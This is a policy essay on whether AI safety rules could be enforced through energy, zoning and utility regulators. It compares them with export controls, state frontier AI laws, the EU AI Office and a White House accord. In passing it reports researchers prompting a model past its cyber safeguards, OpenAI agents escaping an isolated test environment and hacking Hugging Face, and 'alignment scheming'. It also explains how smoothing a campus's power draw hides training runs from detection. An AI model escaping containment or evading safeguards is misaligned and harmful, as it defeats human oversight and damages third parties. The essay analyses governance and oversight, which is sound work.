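# Should AI safety rules be enforced through energy and land-use regulators?

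## What would it mean to govern AI through infrastructure regulators?

Governing AI through infrastructure regulators would mean using the public bodies that control electricity, grid connections, land use, air emissions and public land to enforce safety rules on the companies that build the most capable AI models. These models are developed in data centers, large buildings full of computers, and in the United States a developer needs permission from several agencies to build and power a big one. Legislatures created these agencies to keep power affordable and reliable, limit pollution, and decide which kinds of buildings may stand next to each other. None has a mandate to judge whether an AI model is dangerous.

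Governing AI through infrastructure regulators can be called piggybacking, because it uses an existing agency's powers for a goal, AI safety, that lawmakers never gave the agency. The main alternative is a new body solely responsible for AI risk, usually called an AI licensing authority.

### Frontier training and the risks at issue

Frontier training is the computation that produces the most capable current AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly using huge quantities of text, code and other data until the model performs well. Many thousands of specialized chips share the work and constantly exchange intermediate results. This is fastest when the chips are close together, so developers prefer to put as many as they can on one campus. They can also split a run across campuses, but that takes extra networking and engineering work.

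The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI campus had computing power equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in September 2024 and about 760,000 in late May 2026. The record has doubled roughly every seven months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for computing hardware alone. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It also warns that a whole campus does not necessarily work on a single training run. The same buildings can serve paying users or run several tenants' jobs at once.

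"AI safety" here covers two dangers, loss of control and mass-harm misuse. In loss of control, a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and they cannot correct it or shut it down. In mass-harm misuse, a person uses a model to hurt many people, for instance by making a pathogen. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) quotes OpenAI's April 2025 safety documentation, which described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The article also cites a report commissioned by the state of California that found growing evidence of "alignment scheming", in which a model appears to go along with its developers' aims while working toward others.

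People who attend data center hearings mostly worry about problems other than AI risk. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) lists energy and water demand, noise, strain on the grid and rising household bills. These problems are real, but they vary independently of AI risk. A data center that only streams video could drain the local aquifer, and one that recycles its water, pays all its grid costs and stays under the noise limit could still train a model that helps someone build a weapon.

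### One campus and the bodies it needs

Suppose a developer wants to build a 1-gigawatt (1,000 MW) campus on open land. Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which would put this among the most expensive private construction projects in the country. The developer would have to deal with most of the following bodies.

| Body | What it decides | Legal ground |
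|---|---|---|
| Planning board or city council | Whether a data center may stand on this land, and with what design, noise and water limits | Local zoning code, under powers that state law grants |
| Air-permit office | Whether the site may install and run its turbines and backup engines | Clean Air Act, through state and local programs |
| Electric utility (a company or public enterprise) | Whether, when and on what contract it can serve the load | Its service obligations and approved rates |
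| Public utility commission (PUC) | What the utility may charge, and which contracts, plants and plans it may adopt | State utility law |
| Grid operator | Whether the transmission network can carry the load, and which upgrades it needs | Its federally approved tariff, the published terms of its service |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Whether the rules for interstate transmission and wholesale power are fair | Federal Power Act |
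| Federal land agency, on public land only | Whether to grant a lease or right-of-way | Public-land law, such as the Federal Land Policy and Management Act |

Recent projects have used 0.5 to 1.5 acres per megawatt (Nichols 2025, *The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence*), so this project might cover 500 to 1,500 acres. The planning board may have a large role in approving it or almost none, depending on the zoning code. Where the code allows data centers "by right", a project that meets the written standards needs only administrative approval, and neighbors may not hear of it until construction begins. Atlanta, by contrast, requires a special-use permit for every new data center, and its council can review plans for water, energy and noise. Many codes do not mention data centers, so planners classify them as warehouses or light industry.

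The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets minimum requirements for air permits, but state and local offices issue most of the permits that data centers need, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. The depth of review depends on a site's potential to emit, which is based on what its engines could emit rather than their actual emissions. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* explains that a developer can avoid the strictest review by accepting an enforceable cap on that potential. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026) proposes to let developers build the non-emitting parts of a site before they receive a permit. If that rule becomes final, an air office could be deciding whether to permit a campus's generators after its server halls have been built.

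The utility and its PUC come next. *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (Glosser, 2026) details Idaho's unusually clear version of the arrangement. Under a 2026 statute, a utility can serve any new load above 50 MW only under a contract that the PUC has approved. The contract must pass a "no harm" test, and the customer must pay its full share of the power plants and lines it makes necessary. The test concerns financial harm, because the legislature wanted to keep other customers from having to pay for what a utility builds for a data center that later shrinks or leaves.

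The level above the utility is the grid operator, a regional organization that runs the transmission network across one or more states. FERC oversees six grid operators, which cover nearly two-thirds of the load under FERC-regulated rates, according to its chairman, Laura Swett (2026). Elsewhere, utilities run their own transmission systems, and most of Texas, including OpenAI's Abilene campus, is on a grid largely outside FERC's authority over rates.

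FERC rules on the terms that grid operators and transmission owners set for customers like the campus, but it would not normally vote on the campus itself. In June 2026 it ordered all six operators to defend or rewrite their rules for data centers and other large loads. Commissioner Lindsay See (2026) wrote that decisions on siting, retail service and power supply belong to the states, citing the clause of the Federal Power Act that confines federal authority to matters the states do not regulate. The Energy Department had floated a much broader claim of jurisdiction over large loads, which the commission did not pursue, according to a separate opinion in FERC's docket.

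On October 9, 2026, FERC relied partly on that boundary when it rejected most of a plan by PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. Under the plan, PJM would have curtailed large customers that did not bring matching new generation. The commissioners found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). On November 16, PJM filed a new proposal to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

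On public land, the developer must also lease the site from a federal agency, often the Bureau of Land Management. The agency can negotiate lease terms more freely than an air-permit office can add conditions to a permit, but it loses this leverage if the developer buys private land instead.

### What a utility commission controls

Of all these bodies the PUC has drawn the most attention from people who work on AI policy. In December 2025 NYU's Center on Technology Policy, in *The Hidden Regulators*, drew on interviews with commissioners and staff in 12 states and sorted PUC authority over data centers into five powers:

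- Rulemaking: writing general rules for how utilities operate, including how they treat very large customers.
- Rate setting: deciding what utilities may charge, and with it such terms as minimum bills and exit fees.
- Permitting: approving new infrastructure. In many states a utility must obtain a certificate of public convenience and necessity before it builds a power plant.
- Planning: reviewing the utility's long-range forecasts of demand and the supply it intends to build or buy.
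- Advising: giving legislators and other officials the commission's expert view.

Scott Babwah Brennen, the report's co-author, told Pluribus News that public utility commissions (PUCs) have become "important, if indirect, regulators of AI" (*Public utility commissions under microscope as proxy AI regulators*). The word "indirect" matters because a PUC regulates the utility, not the data center or the company that trains models inside it.

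A utility regulator can be several steps removed from the AI developer whose work it would govern. Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Related Digital are planning a 1,383 MW data center on 575 acres of farmland in Saline Township, Michigan, according to Mathews in *MPSC Approves DTE’s Application To Service Saline Data Center* (2025). The Michigan Public Service Commission's approval covered two contracts between the utility, DTE Electric, and an Oracle subsidiary, Green Chile Ventures, not the data center itself. The commission has no authority over where data centers go, how developers build them or how much water they use, as it states in *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025). A rule about OpenAI's training runs would have to pass from the commission to DTE, from DTE to Oracle's subsidiary, and from Oracle to OpenAI, with a private contract at each step after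 the first.

The commission set demanding terms within its own field. The supply contract runs for at least 19 years, against five under the standard tariff. The customer pays for at least 80% of its contracted electricity whether it uses it or not, and owes up to ten years of minimum bills if it closes early. DTE must absorb any cost of serving the site that it cannot recover from the customer. The commission also ordered studies of the campus's effect on DTE's renewable energy and efficiency targets. These terms all concern money, reliability or the energy mix, yet the approval was still challenged in court. The commission had refused the Michigan attorney general's request for a contested case, a trial-like hearing with evidence and cross-examination. *AG Nessel Files Appeal of MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (Michigan Attorney General, 2026) announced the appeal in April.

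### Four ways to use these powers for AI safety

Governing AI through infrastructure can mean quite different things, and the differences matter more than the choice of agency.

The mildest way to use infrastructure regulators is to gather information. A gigawatt campus requires zoning applications, air permits and utility filings, many of them public. Epoch AI already uses these records, and forecast the opening dates of Microsoft's Fairwater and Meta's Hyperion campuses partly from timelines in permit applications. The documents list megawatts and generators, which is enough to find a campus but not to know what runs there. To learn that, a government could require applicants to disclose who will use the chips and whether they plan frontier training. Even the existing filings take effort to use, and NYU's Center on Technology Policy complains of clunky websites and obscurely named proceedings.

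Regulators can also attach conditions to an approval, such as Michigan's minimum bills and exit payments. An AI safety condition might require secure storage of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or outside testing before a large training run. The agency would then have to decide whether the company had complied, and a zoning board has no staff to do that. A certificate condition would avoid most of this work by requiring the applicant to hold a valid approval from an expert agency. The board would only have to check that the approval exists.

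Regulators can also delay or refuse a project, which is a blunter use of their powers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, lists state and regional measures that campaigners can pursue to "stop, slow, and restrict" data center development. The most sweeping is a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to building or approving data centers, which affects every operator in the area regardless of what its computing is used for. Refusing a project because of AI risk would be narrower and harder to defend, because the agency would have to explain why the applicant's models, which may not exist yet, justify rejecting a building that meets the code.

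The last use is cutting power to a campus that is already running. Grid authorities can already do this in emergencies. Under the Michigan order, in a shortage DTE must reduce or interrupt the Saline campus's supply before it cuts off any other customer. According to EPA, the Energy Department issued emergency orders to grid operators and other energy providers during hot weather in 2026, and some of the orders required data centers to switch to their own backup generators as a last resort. An AI safety version would let some authority order disconnection because of what a model was doing. But a campus could use its backup generators to keep computing after the utility disconnected it.

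### Licensing a model instead of a site

An AI licensing authority would be a body whose main job is to approve, set conditions on or block advanced AI models or their developers. The United States has none, though members of Congress have introduced bills that would move toward creating one. The closest federal equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which evaluates advanced models but cannot block them. A licensing law would probably set a compute threshold, commonly 10^26 training operations, above which legal duties begin. The authority might license each developer once, as a state licenses a hospital, review each model before training or release, or do both.

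A planning board asks how a building will affect its surroundings, whereas a licensing authority would ask what an AI model can do, how it behaves under testing, and whether its developer can keep it secure and under control.

The timing also differs, because officials approve a site before anyone has trained a model there. The largest campuses go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and then run for decades. At Saline, the commission set terms for at least 19 years, during which the tenants could train many generations of models that were unknown when the commission voted. A licensing authority could wait until there was a model to test, and could review it again when the developer changed it.

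Sites also don't stay with one developer. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 as owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic, and Colossus 2 as shared by SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. A safety condition in a site's permit would bind the permit holder, but might not cover a new tenant with different models and safeguards. A license would apply to the developer or the model at any site. But a licensing authority would need to know when a large training run is under way, and a company trying to avoid licensing could understate the run or leave it unreported much more easily than it could hide a building that uses more electricity than San Diego.

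## Are energy and land bodies the only agencies that can already reach frontier AI?

The case for enforcing AI safety rules through infrastructure regulators assumes that they are the only public bodies with real power over frontier developers today. In its strongest form, the argument is that a developer can decline to sign a safety pledge or share a model with government testers, but it cannot lawfully build a data center campus without local approval or run gas turbines without an air permit. Legislatures passed these laws long ago, so nobody has to wait for an AI statute. Officials also decide early, while the campus is still a set of drawings and a refusal costs the developer far less than it would later. An agency that acts only after training faces a company that has already spent billions on a finished model and has customers paying for it.

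Congress has passed little AI legislation, which gives the premise some support. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes many federal AI bills and very limited movement toward enacting any. The one it examines most closely is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from mid-2026. The draft would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but it would exempt laws of general applicability. Zoning codes and utility tariffs are mostly laws of that kind, so the draft could block state AI safety laws without limiting planning boards. But the exemption might not cover a permit condition about model testing, since such a condition looks a lot like a rule that specifically regulates AI development.

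The claim that only energy and land bodies can already reach frontier AI became harder to defend on June 12, 2026. That day, the Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours, with no AI statute to rely on.

### The export-control letter of June 12, 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive security work.

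At 5:21 p.m. Eastern on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter immediately required the company to have a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. "Foreign person" covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the rule also applied to people living in the United States and to some of Anthropic's own staff.

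The order concerned foreigners, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. It left its older models running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern.

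The concern came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that the administration imposed controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness," Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

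Anthropic answered that the bypass exposed nothing special, because every weaker model it tested on the same tasks, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defense, but they are specific enough for others to repeat. If the results are right, losing access to Fable 5 on June 12 did very little to limit what an attacker could do.

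Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a tool of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls. BIS can use one to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for a particular export. BIS does not have to publish a draft rule or take comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers connected with China. Using one to bar every foreign national from a product was new.

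BIS's head, Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications but do not have to sign off on these letters. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing models was CAISI's job. Neither his testimony nor Anthropic's account establishes whether CAISI had tested the bypass before the letter went out. Anthropic does report that CAISI researchers later tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with the worldwide withdrawal if it was justified by the old safeguards' weakness.

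Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, dropping the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign staff, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce lifted the remaining controls that day, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

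Anthropic also promised to give designated government agencies expanded early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help test them. It will tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and set aside computing power for government testing. A licensing authority would want much the same commitments, and Commerce got them in under three weeks, but only from one company, after a private letter, with no published standard that other developers could read in advance. Rozenshtein noted in June that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities.

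### Is answering a prompt an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two provisions that supported Commerce's letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. If Commerce had no legal power to send the letter, the premise could still hold in a weaker form.

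Both require an export. The rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But the developer has to "release" technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not a release, because the user receives only text and never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release.

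Other parts of the government's own record also cast doubt on BIS's authority over remote use. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would have little purpose if BIS already had that authority.

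Commerce has two possible replies. One relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough prompting can extract much of a model's ability, access starts to resemble handing over the technology. *Harvard Law Review* answers with an analogy from the same regulations. They expressly exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

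The other reply is that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for making a cyber weapon might qualify. Rozenshtein raises this theory, and a separate article in Just Security argues that frontier models can likely generate technical information that export rules already control. This is a better argument than the one about distillation, because a developer plainly releases an answer to the person who asked for it. But it would support a control only on dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick's letter covered the two models as a whole, including any answer about a recipe or a tax form.

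The letter also reached beyond the subject of section 744.22, which is military intelligence in listed countries. It applied worldwide and covered, for example, a schoolteacher in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce some factual grounds for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide license requirement on that concern.

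Before the letter's text became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". After it did, *Harvard Law Review* found the legal backing novel and uncertain. The critics have the better case under the published rules, at least for ordinary users. No court has decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

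The unsettled law matters less to the premise than it might seem, because Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening even though it thought the order was wrong. A developer that wanted to fight would have to either keep serving foreign users and risk penalties under export law, or shut down first and sue later. If legal doubt disqualified a power, it would disqualify the infrastructure regulators' powers too, because no court has approved using zoning or utility law to control AI risk.

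Commerce could also control a model's weights, which would rest on firmer legal ground and could take effect before release. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them, but it would reach foreign employees who work with them directly. This matters more before release, because training a model involves staff working on its weights every day. A letter like Lutnick's, sent while a model was still in training, could shut a lab's foreign researchers out of the project. Commerce has not tried this. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights might bar some of the people needed to fix a safety problem and could drive foreign talent away from American labs. Using such a control to slow a training run would be clumsy, but it would not require a new statute.

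### Other federal powers that need no AI law

Commerce also had a formal role in AI training before 2026. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial mobilization, to direct Commerce to collect reports from companies training or planning to train models using more than 10^26 operations. These companies were to report their safety test results and how they protected their model weights. The order required only information and gave no official the right to stop a training run, but it let a federal department ask about training before it started. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though a later president could revive the arrangement without going to Congress.

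The Defense Department has power over AI developers as a customer. In February 2026 it labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to provide a model without guardrails against use in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The label barred the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The department used its power to push for fewer safeguards, so we can't assume that every agency able to reach a frontier developer will push for more.

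### The state frontier laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law specifically about frontier AI. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put their heaviest duties on "large" developers, defined as having annual revenue above $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The core duties are nearly the same in each law. A large developer must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks that covers the security of its model weights and its decisions about releasing models or using them internally. Any frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. The laws differ mainly in who administers them and how severe the penalties are.

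California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The state's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports, which are due within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that this office will have the power to write rules. Officials can therefore add detail as models change, which makes the New York law easier to extend than the others.

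Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency administers it, but only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois is the only one of the three to require outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the report and send it to the state, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

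None of these agencies can order a developer to stop. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the current state measures with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. The fines are also small. Three million dollars is well under 1% of the revenue at which a developer counts as "large".

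State legislatures have already assigned AI safety to existing agencies that were not set up to judge AI models. They gave two of these laws to emergency-management agencies and one to a financial regulator. This differs from relying on a PUC's existing powers because the legislatures voted to assign the job, wrote down the duties, and in New York's case created an office to do the work.

States can also use laws that weren't written for AI. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The suit's two main claims are that OpenAI's conduct is a "public nuisance" under state law and that its promises about safety were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).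 Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI responds that every major lab faces the same challenge and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

The suit matters here because the agents caused the damage during an internal evaluation, and because the complaint covers how OpenAI develops and trains models as well as what it sells. A judge who agreed with Bonta could put conditions on training. But such suits start after something has gone wrong and may take years, and nobody yet knows whether courts will accept the nuisance theory.

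### The EU AI Office

Outside the United States, the European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models from August 2025 and empowered the European Commission to enforce them, through its AI Office, from August 2, 2026. The office can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, the Commission can restrict a model in the EU or require the provider to withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

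The Act also imposes a duty that can apply before a model is released. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed 10^25. A developer that plans its computing in advance may know this before training ends. CSIS adds that the EU can also designate smaller models, and that its rules cover more kinds of harm than any current US state law.

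The AI Office's power over developers depends on the European market. It can keep a model from European customers, which few large developers would readily accept, but it has no authority to halt a training run in Wisconsin. A model that an American developer trains and uses only in the United States is largely outside its authority.

### CAISI, the June order and the White House accord

The federal offices that know the most about frontier models have the least formal power. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release, according to a CSIS report. The agreements are voluntary. CAISI can test the models a company gives it and report the results to the company and the government, but it has no authority to demand a model or delay its release.

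President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 kept the same approach. It told agencies to build a voluntary framework in which developers could share a model with the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points this out while sharply criticizing the Commerce letter that followed ten days later.

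Developers that saw Fable 5 disappear overnight after that letter have good reason to cooperate voluntarily with CAISI, whatever CAISI's own powers are. At a July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that labs had now seen that BIS could restrict a model's spread if its developer bypassed the June framework. The letter may have had an effect even before the hearing. On June 26 another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, objects that relying on such pressure leaves the government with blunt tools and no trusted, standard process for evaluating a model or choosing a proportionate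 remedy.

The latest federal step is the White House accord of September 29, 2026, in which six companies promised internal safety controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

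- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such access is close to the loss-of-control danger and to what happened at Hugging Face, so on paper the accord addresses AI safety more directly than any utility order does. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House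 has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### What is left of the premise

The table compares these bodies. "Construction" means the period before a campus runs, "training" includes a developer's in-house use of a model, and "release" includes sales and access afterwards.

| Agency | What it can compel | Stage | Has it used the power for AI safety? |
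|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure regulators | Approval to build or connect; terms on cost, reliability, land use and pollution | Construction | No clear case |
| Commerce Department (BIS) | A license before foreign persons get access | Release; perhaps training, through foreign staff | Yes, in June 2026 |
| CAISI | Nothing; it tests by agreement | Mostly just before release | Yes, with companies' consent |
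| Defense Department | Exclusion from military supply chains | Release | No; its dispute with Anthropic was over removing guardrails |
| California emergency office and attorney general | Safety plans, incident reports, fines; court orders under general law | Training and release | Yes, in the November 2026 suit under general law |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Safety plans, incident reports, compliance with its own rules | Training and release | Law starts January 2027 |
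| Illinois emergency agency and attorney general | The same core duties, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Training and release | Law starts January 2027 |
| EU AI Office | Documents, evaluations, fines, withdrawal from the EU market | Notice during training; release | Enforcement powers date only from August 2026 |
| White House task force | Nothing; companies made pledges | Training and release | Yes, by voluntary accord |

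The premise is false for frontier AI in general. The US Commerce Department forced the withdrawal of two frontier models, California is asking a court to change how OpenAI develops its systems, and the EU can order a recall. None of them had to go through a planning board or a public utility commission, and officials in all three governments have at least tried to address what models do.

The claim holds more narrowly, for the stage before training. An American developer that wants to build a new gigawatt campus needs permission only from infrastructure regulators. The state laws require plans and reports, the EU requires a notification, and export controls have so far applied to finished models. If the aim is a public decision before the computing power exists, energy and land bodies are the only ones in the United States that can now make it.

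But that decision concerns a building and its power supply. No American agency of any kind has to approve a training run.

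## How much control over a training run does control of power and land give?

Building and power permits limit how much computing a data center campus can do. That limit would be a strong tool for AI safety if dangerous training runs needed so much electricity that only a few giant sites could host them, and if officials could tell when a site was hosting one. As of December 2026, both assumptions look weak, the first mainly because training has become much more efficient.

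### What a site regulator can see

Planners and utilities mostly learn how big a site is. Nichols puts building area at 5,000 to 12,000 square feet per megawatt of computing load, so officials can check an applicant's floor plan against the power request. Older sites built by the big cloud companies typically connected at 20 to 50 MW, while utilities now get requests for 300 to 1,000 MW at a single campus. Loudoun County, Virginia, requires every data center rezoning to include a plan of the full buildout, with its power feeds and cooling, so a developer cannot present a huge campus one hall at a time. The utility also knows when the site connects and how much electricity it then uses.

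Outside researchers can use such records to estimate computing power. Epoch AI combines permits with satellite images, measuring the cooling equipment in the images to work out how much heat a building gives off and therefore how much power it draws. It can then convert power into chips, as it did when it turned the total power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centers into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Working out how much of each building a given developer is using is harder than counting the buildings. Epoch AI's analyst had no great estimate of the compute that each of the five best-resourced frontier developers uses, and was less sure about Anthropic than about OpenAI.

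None of these records shows what the chips are doing, and an operator can use software to switch a hall between training models and serving customers without telling anyone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the public should be able to track: how compute is allocated, how much AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company, because that is where the information is.

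### Reading a workload from its power draw

A large training run does show up in a site's electricity use. The chips pause whenever they exchange results and draw much less power while they wait, so the whole site's load rises and falls with them. Meta's engineers reported in 2024 that these swings could change a data center's draw by tens of megawatts almost instantly while training the Llama 3 models. Serving customers produces a smoother load because millions of people send requests independently, and the total varies with the time of day.

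In 2022 MIT's Supercloud project published labeled recordings of computing jobs and challenged other researchers to identify the type of neural network being trained from about a minute of sensor readings, including power. Those readings came from individual chips, which a utility can't access. A billing meter usually records consumption over 15 minutes or an hour, which averages away swings that last seconds. To see those swings, a regulator would need a faster meter at the substation. A public utility commission could probably justify one on reliability grounds, because sudden swings also cause problems for the grid.

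In a 2025 paper on power stabilization, engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia warned that swings in power demand at the wrong frequency could physically damage grid equipment. They described flattening the swings by running filler calculations during the pauses, smoothing power inside the chip, and adding batteries. Each of these methods also removes the pattern that would reveal a training run, so a grid operator that makes a campus smooth its load to protect the grid also makes its training runs harder to detect.

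Changes in training methods also make it harder to tell from power use whether a data center is training a model. In reinforcement learning, the stage after a model's initial training on text, the model makes huge numbers of attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Much of this work is generating text, which is also what a chatbot does when it answers a customer, so a meter outside the building may show little difference between the two.

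A power reading is more useful as an upper limit on the size of a training run. If a site used very little electricity, it cannot have carried out an enormous run, whatever its owner reports. Verification researchers who want more than this usually propose monitoring the hardware more directly. In a 2025 paper on verifying international AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggested attaching monitoring devices to AI chips, building security features into the chips, and setting up whistleblower programs. Zoning boards and utilities have no obvious authority to require the first two.

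### How much electricity do 10^26 operations take?

An operation, the unit in which the state frontier laws set their 10^26 line, is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The energy needed follows from a short formula:

energy = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilization) × power per chip

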